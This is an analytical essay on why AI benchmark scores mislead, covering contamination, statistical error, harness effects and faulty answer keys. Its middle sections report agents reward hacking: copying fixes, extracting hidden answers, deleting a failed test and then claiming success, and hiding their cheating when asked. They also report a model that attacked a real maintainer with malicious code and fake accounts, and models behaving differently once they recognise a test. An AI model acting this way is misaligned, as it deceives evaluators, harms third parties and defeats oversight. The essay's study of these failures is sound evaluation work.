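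The reply holds if a model has learned the facts, but not if it has only memorised the questions. A few hundred anatomy questions sample the thousands of facts a test could cover. A model that has studied anatomy will do about as well on a different few hundred, but one that has memorised these answers may not. Evaluators can tell the difference by asking new questions about the same facts. The reply is weaker still for a reasoning benchmark, because a model that has read the worked solution doesn't need to reason.

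### Writing a new test of the same kind

The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. The new test, GSM1k, matched GSM8K in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

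GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The gap appeared across nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, had little or no gap. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

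Zhang and colleagues then checked whether models with larger gaps also gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K's test questions, as they would if they had trained on it. The relationship was positive but loose. They report its strength as 0.36, but call this a correlation in one place and a squared correlation in others, so the two measures shared either about 13% or 36% of their variation. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps even though it gave the test questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. The researchers suspect that some of the gaps not explained by copied test questions come from training on imitations of them and from choosing model versions by their benchmark scores.

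Leading models may have small gaps because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models are good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen the test makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

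A gap between matched tests doesn't prove memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new test might be harder in a way nobody matched, or that models might have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its questions. The human solving times make the first possibility less likely, although two problems can be equally hard for people while one is harder for a model.

GSM1k soon became too easy to separate the best models. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company stopped updating in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% and four others scored above 95%. These scores are higher than they would have been in the original study, because people checked the answers and didn't penalise odd formatting.

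### The same problems with new numbers

Writing a new test is expensive, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, automated the process. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 problems. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues offered contamination as one explanation, and also suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

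Harder arithmetic explains at least part of the drop. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines a template about a child's toys. The original problem had 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original. Models make more mistakes on larger sums. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three sums right was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though one template may not represent the other 99.

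Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new problems contained larger numbers overall. They repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect disappeared in four of those eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

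This makes it hard to defend a general claim that models can't reason, but it doesn't show that the other twelve models were free of contamination, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The models Długosz and colleagues tested were also all small and fairly old.

In the 2024 paper, scores fell by up to 65% when problems included an added sentence that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh worked, had not released those problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting sentences. Scores fell about as much as in the original study, but many of the new sentences could reasonably have changed the answer, such as one saying that an item had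 been on sale for €12 the month before. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 sentences to be irrelevant, and on those problems scores fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The rerun's sentences may differ from Apple's. Another model that checked them would have kept 36% instead of 12%, but the result was the same with its selection. Current models therefore seem to handle irrelevant details in simple word problems well. They also handle new numbers. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B all scored about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and scored similarly on GSM8K.

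### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is a more current problem in coding tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models.

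On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and memorised solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

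These percentages apply only to the problems that were hard for o3. The percentages amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model can gain points if it has learned what the hidden tests require.

GPT-5.2 seems to have seen the questions before. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web software Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, and it would be useful in ordinary work. But the benchmark was meant to test whether a model could repair code from a description, and the model succeeded here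 partly because it knew how Django's programmers had done it.

OpenAI looked more widely for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's identification number.

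Some examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix exactly, but its prompt included a hint that practically described the change. Gemini's example is harder to explain without memorization. GPT-5 had the solutions while it questioned the models, so another model checked that its questions hadn't given too much away. The exercise is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

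OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, but memorisation may explain other passes. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 mentions evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro.

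### Keeping the questions secret

OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, and advises anyone who does publish a benchmark to protect it with a password. Secrecy prevents direct copying if the questions stay secret, but evaluators usually have to send them to a company's servers to test its models. Zhang and colleagues prepared for a leak by holding back a few extra GSM1k problems from testing. If a model later did much better on the used problems than on the held-back ones, they would have reason to suspect a leak. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025 so that others could examine it.

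Secrecy offers less protection against the other routes, because a developer can still train a model on problems in the same style, or submit many versions to a private test and keep the best. Outsiders also find it harder to spot faults in a private test. Ganhotra objects that companies now advertise scores on internal coding tests that nobody else can check, and that OpenAI didn't release its verdicts on individual tasks when it rejected the two public benchmarks. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from private tests, come with audit results, the checks for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

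## Can an AI agent earn a score without doing the work?

During a test, an agent may use its tools to find the answers or interfere with the grading. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. Keeping questions private makes it harder for them to leak into training data, but an agent can reward hack without having seen the answers in advance.

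### What a grader can check

An agent benchmark usually gives the model a task and a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools, records each step. When the agent finishes, the grader checks the result. For example, it may run tests on a program the agent edited, or compare the agent's answer in a web-browsing task with a reference answer.

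These checks cover only a sample of what the user wants, so an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task. Suppose the task is to make a program faster without changing its results, and the grader times the new version on 20 inputs and compares its outputs with the original's. A program that stored the 20 correct outputs would pass but be useless. Testing more inputs would help, but the grader still couldn't test everything. The checks work well as long as doing the task is the easiest way to pass them.

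In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. Some benchmarks leave the reference answers where the agent can reach them. Others don't properly separate the agent from the grader, so the agent can alter something the grader relies on, or they accept a report that the agent could have changed. Unnecessary sandbox permissions make such tampering easier. If the grader is a language model, text in the agent's answer may affect the score it gives. Checks can also be too weak, for instance giving full marks to any answer with the right keywords.

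Access to the answers has already inflated a published benchmark score. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' stored history. Counting the copied answers as failures lowers its score to about 61%. It might have solved some of those problems unaided, so its score without copying would lie somewhere between the two figures.

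### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack to search for such flaws automatically. It directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, scan the code for the eight classes of flaw, and then try to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

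BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and command-line work. It produced a working exploit for every benchmark, and on nine of the ten it achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks.

A high score on one of those nine is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked how the agent got it. But the audit doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because BenchJack was told to find exploits, while a model on an ordinary run is told to do the task. The audit shows how much cheating could add to a score. How much it actually adds depends on how often models cheat.

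The researchers also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks by alternating between finding exploits and fixing the flaws behind them. On four benchmarks, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, or OSWorld, which tests desktop computing. These four benchmarks had no fatal design flaws, so benchmarks with worse designs may need rebuilding. A stronger agent might also find exploits that BenchJack missed, just as later models found cues that HellaSwag's filter had left in.

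Stricter checks can reject good work, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified did before OpenAI stopped using it. A better first step is to move the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach, which makes cheating harder without changing what counts as a correct solution. Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before releasing a benchmark.

### How often models cheat

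The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

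Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's reported range, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%. The developer doesn't explain it either, since Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious failure in an assistant, but it is weak evidence that the same agent would tamper with a coding test. The rates therefore don't directly measure how much cheating has raised a model's score on another benchmark.

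Cheating rates also vary a lot with the task. Gray Swan found the same low rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A tentative write-up, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating happened in two of the environments.

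Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, used records of past runs to compare models on the same research tasks. A run with *k* instances of reward hacking scores 1/(1 + *k*), so a clean run scores 1 and a run with one instance scores 0.5. On tasks that involved further training a language model, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 over 12 runs, which means that one run had a single instance. GLM-5.2, an open model, averaged 0.77, which means that between three and five of its 12 runs included reward hacking. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

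Shi and colleagues also measured how much the model and the task each explained differences in six research habits, such as whether an agent persists with a failing idea or tries another. The model explained a median of 43% of the variation and the task 7%. Those figures don't apply to cheating, which is not one of the six habits and depends on whether the task offers an opportunity.

Agents also misbehave outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about the same share. In one case of misrepresentation, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

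### What cheating does to a score

Suppose a model can honestly solve a share *s* of a benchmark's tasks and cheats in a share *c* of its runs. If cheating always works and is equally likely on every task, its score will be

*s*(1 − *c*) + *c*.

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks would score 60.3% if it cheated in 0.8% of runs, and 85.1% if it cheated in 62.8%. If it cheated in 20% of runs, it would score 68% and rank above a model that can solve 65% and never cheats.

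Evaluators who detect the cheating still have to decide how to count it. The table shows three options for the model that can solve 60% of the tasks and cheats in 20% of runs.

| When the model cheats | Cheating counts as success | Cheating counts as failure | Evaluators leave out those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often on all tasks | 68% | 48% | 60% |
| Only on tasks it can't solve | 80% | 60% | 75% |

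Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated gives the right answer in the first case, and counting them as failures gives it in the second. To choose correctly, the evaluators need to know which tasks the model cheated on and whether it could have solved them. They can't learn this from the cheating rate alone, so they need to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did.

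Cheating made one prominent measurement almost unusable. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

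The higher figure, 270 hours, is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the figure is an extrapolation. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. That result may understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

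Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In Claude Fable 5.2's runs, the model's descriptions of its solutions looked fine but gave different numbers from its code. While checking those runs, peralice had at first suspected that the grader was wrongly flagging honest work. Shi and colleagues found that research agents' logged results supported only 16% to 29% of the improvements the agents claimed.

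Reading every transcript by hand would take too long, so evaluators use software to find suspicious ones. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the American standards agency NIST, built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. People then checked each successful case it reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) instead plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

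### When a model recognises the test

Sometimes an agent cheats after working out which test it is taking. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. The model's final answers were correct, but it hadn't found them by the intended kind of search.

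A safety test score is supposed to show how a model behaves in ordinary use. If the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the score is misleading even if the grader works perfectly. Models can also misjudge whether a situation is a test, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

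Mythos 5 may have attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's summary of its work so far, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

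The model's statements about the situation were therefore poor predictors of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found this gap between statements and actions in six of the seven models they compared, though its size depended on how they worded the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three. Another weakness of the replays is that the model may have recognised them as simulations despite the added evidence. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

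The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognize the test. Only better training would make a model safer in ordinary use.

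#### Knowing that it is a test and knowing what it tests

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared each model's success in safety tests with its success in similar situations in production, meaning real use by customers. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studies long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

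All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose, which suggests misunderstanding the test lowered their scores. For example, an agent that thinks the test is about persistence might bypass a restriction it would respect in ordinary work.

Hsu and Arnesen checked whether the model's idea of the test affects its behaviour by changing what they told it. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that the swing was 74 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

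In peralice's experiment, adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line barely affected the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at the objective, since telling a model that its behaviour is being measured gives it a reason not to take the shortcut.

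Recognizing a test can affect what a model does even if the model never mentions the test. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for signs of this recognition in its models' internal computations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that these signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The essay objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

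#### From test behaviour to ordinary behaviour

People also know when they are taking an exam, and the high-school students in Cordón and Day's experiment read differently when they knew they were being tested. Recognising a test invalidates a model's score only when recognition changes the behaviour the score is supposed to represent. If a model identified every test but behaved exactly as it does at work, its scores would still be good evidence about its work.

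Evaluators can't correct for this by adjusting every score in the same direction. Hsu and Arnesen's models looked less safe in tests than in production, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told the benchmark measured its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated, partly because some models say the same thing in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it has guessed the test's purpose.

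Making tests more realistic helps, but comparing test results with records of ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a more direct check. OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two. Outsiders have difficulty making this comparison because developers hold most of the records, although Zhang's study of coding sessions drew partly on a public collection.

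## How much of a score comes from chance, test setup and faulty questions?

A score can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions and doesn't cheat. If the designers had picked 500 other questions of the same kind, the model would probably have got a slightly different share right. Its score on the same questions can also change from day to day or with different software. These differences are often as large as the gaps between the top models on a leaderboard.

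### The luck of the questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The model's skill is the share of the whole supply it would get right, and its score is an estimate of that share. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. For *n* independent items marked right or wrong, and a score of *p*, it is

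√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that range would take four times as many items.

Comparing two models combines the uncertainty of both scores. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points and the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The gap must then be at least about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

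Evaluators can detect smaller gaps between two models by giving both the same items and comparing the results item by item. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of that error cancels out. Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 78% on the same 500 items. Both are right on 370 items, both are wrong on 70, A alone is right on 40, and B alone is right on 20. Only the 60 items where the results differ help show which model is better. The 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.5 points when the models are compared item by item, and 2.5 points when their scores are treated as independent. With the smaller error, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which could not be concluded from the separate totals.

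In general, if *r* is the correlation between the two models' item scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>).

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.8 points and their question-level scores have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about 3.5 points is statistically significant at the 5% level. Readers can't calculate this from two published totals, so Miller asks developers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

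Chance affects a score more when the questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong, so each extra question on that passage adds less information than a question on a new one. For one model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points by treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points by allowing for the shared passages. A test with about 1,000 independent questions would have had the same 1.34-point error.

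All these calculations assume that the questions were drawn at random, but benchmark designers seldom choose them that way. The standard error estimates how much a score might change with more questions from the same writers and methods. It doesn't account for the risk that those methods left out part of the ability, so it usually understates the uncertainty in claims about anything as broad as reasoning.

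Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The standard errors that evaluators do report may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software makes them 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3 and 4.5.

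### The luck of the answers

A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The formula above already includes this variation, and evaluators can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

Miller considers a case where a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the items, from 0 to 1. With one answer per item, a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from which items are on the test, and two thirds comes from randomness in the answers. On 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points with one answer per item and 1.6 with four. More repeats can't bring it below 1.3, because they don't reduce the variance from the choice of items.

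Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token. At zero temperature, a model always passes a true-or-false item that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fails one that it used to get right 40% of the time. The score becomes more repeatable, but it depends more on which items are on the test. In Miller's example, the variance due to the choice of items triples, while the total variance stays the same.

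Zero temperature doesn't make agents fully repeatable either. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models, each in two harnesses. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at zero temperature. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

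Some developers now average several runs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, gives the mean of four runs on each agent benchmark. If the runs are independent, this mean varies by chance half as much as the score from a single run.

### One model, two scores

The choice of harness can affect a score far more than chance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goal itself. Its scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

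The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it shortens long histories by replacing old material with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

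The harness also affects how much a larger reasoning budget helps. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark gives the following scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
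| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, though low effort did worse than none. In the adapted harness, effort made almost no difference, partly because the scores were already close to 100%. The claim that more reasoning helps on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore true of this model only in the standard harness.

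GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% supports the claim that the model, combined with OpenAI's memory features, can solve these games as efficiently as the human baseline requires. This figure is most relevant to customers who would use those features. The score of 70.3% measures how the model does through a minimal interface that is the same for every developer, so it is the right figure for comparing developers on those terms. It doesn't show that the model can't solve the remaining games.

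OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under standard conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Giving every model the same harness lowers some models' scores more than others'. Switching from an adapted harness to the standard one lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by about 48. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lost about 16, if the 97.7% that ARC Prize lists for it came from an adapted harness, as seems likely. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on ARC Prize's list. With an adapted harness, though, the score also reflects how well the developer designed the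 memory features.

Differences in test setup also affect trends. ARC Prize's list has GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an apparent rise of 92 points in two months. But GPT-5.6 was tested with the standard harness and GPT-6 with the adapted one. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise of about 55 points.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that coding benchmarks generally have this problem. They contend that changing one part of an agent's setup can move its score about as much as replacing the model with the next generation. Prompt format also matters in simpler tests. In the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, reordering the answer options sometimes reversed the ranking of two models.

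### Computing resources and lost runs

An AI agent that edits and runs programs can fail a task because its computer is slow or overloaded. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The gap was too large to plausibly be due to chance, and Anthropic notes that the leading models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

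Evaluators choose how many processors and how much memory each task gets. The developers of the Laguna models gave each Terminal-Bench task 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 processors and 8 gigabytes for each task in the other coding benchmarks they used. This was reasonable because Terminal-Bench tasks are more demanding, but a team with less hardware might get a lower score from the same model.

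Infrastructure failures can also look like model failures. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes a model that scored zero when the testing system was overloaded and 34.7% on a clean rerun. A zero is suspicious enough to prompt a check, but smaller errors are easy to miss. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains one cause. In many interactive tests, the grader runs only after the agent ends the episode in a particular way, such as calling a certain tool. If the harness ends the episode differently, the grader may never run, and the software usually records the missing grade as a failure.

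Leaving out tasks affected by infrastructure trouble also makes a score uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for this reason when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

The standard error doesn't account for any of this, because it is calculated as if errors on different items were independent, and an overloaded server can spoil hundreds of items at once. Adding items would make the score look more precise without correcting it.

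### Wrong answer keys

Errors in some benchmark questions cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5% of all the benchmark's questions contained an error. Some had the wrong answer in the key, while others were unclear or had more than one right answer.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the score of an accurate model and can put a worse one ahead of it. Suppose the key is wrong for 6 of 100 questions. Model A answers every question correctly and scores 94%. Model B misses two of the 94 sound questions but gives the key's wrong answer on three of the faulty ones, so it scores 95% and ranks first. Model B might have made the same mistakes as the question writers, or it might have memorised the key.

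Harder tests can also contain errors, because fewer people can check the answers and designers sometimes use software to produce them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of medical calculations whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4. In one item, GPT-4 had apparently mixed up haemoglobin and albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible value. In another, faulty code counted part of a coma score twice. A third item required a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's was low. The correct response is that the question has no answer, and the auditors suggest making that the new key.

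Other kinds of test also contain errors. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found substantial errors in the reference answers of every public benchmark for structured output, such as JSON, that it reviewed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which a system turns ordinary questions into database queries. The audit found that correcting the faulty questions and answers could change which method ranked higher.

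Errors persist because designers seldom revisit an answer key after publishing it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some of these errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmarks had copied unchanged. They looked for suspect items by comparing models of different strength. Stronger models should be more likely to match the key, so if they are less likely to match it, the key may be wrong. Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or too subjective for a single right answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag.

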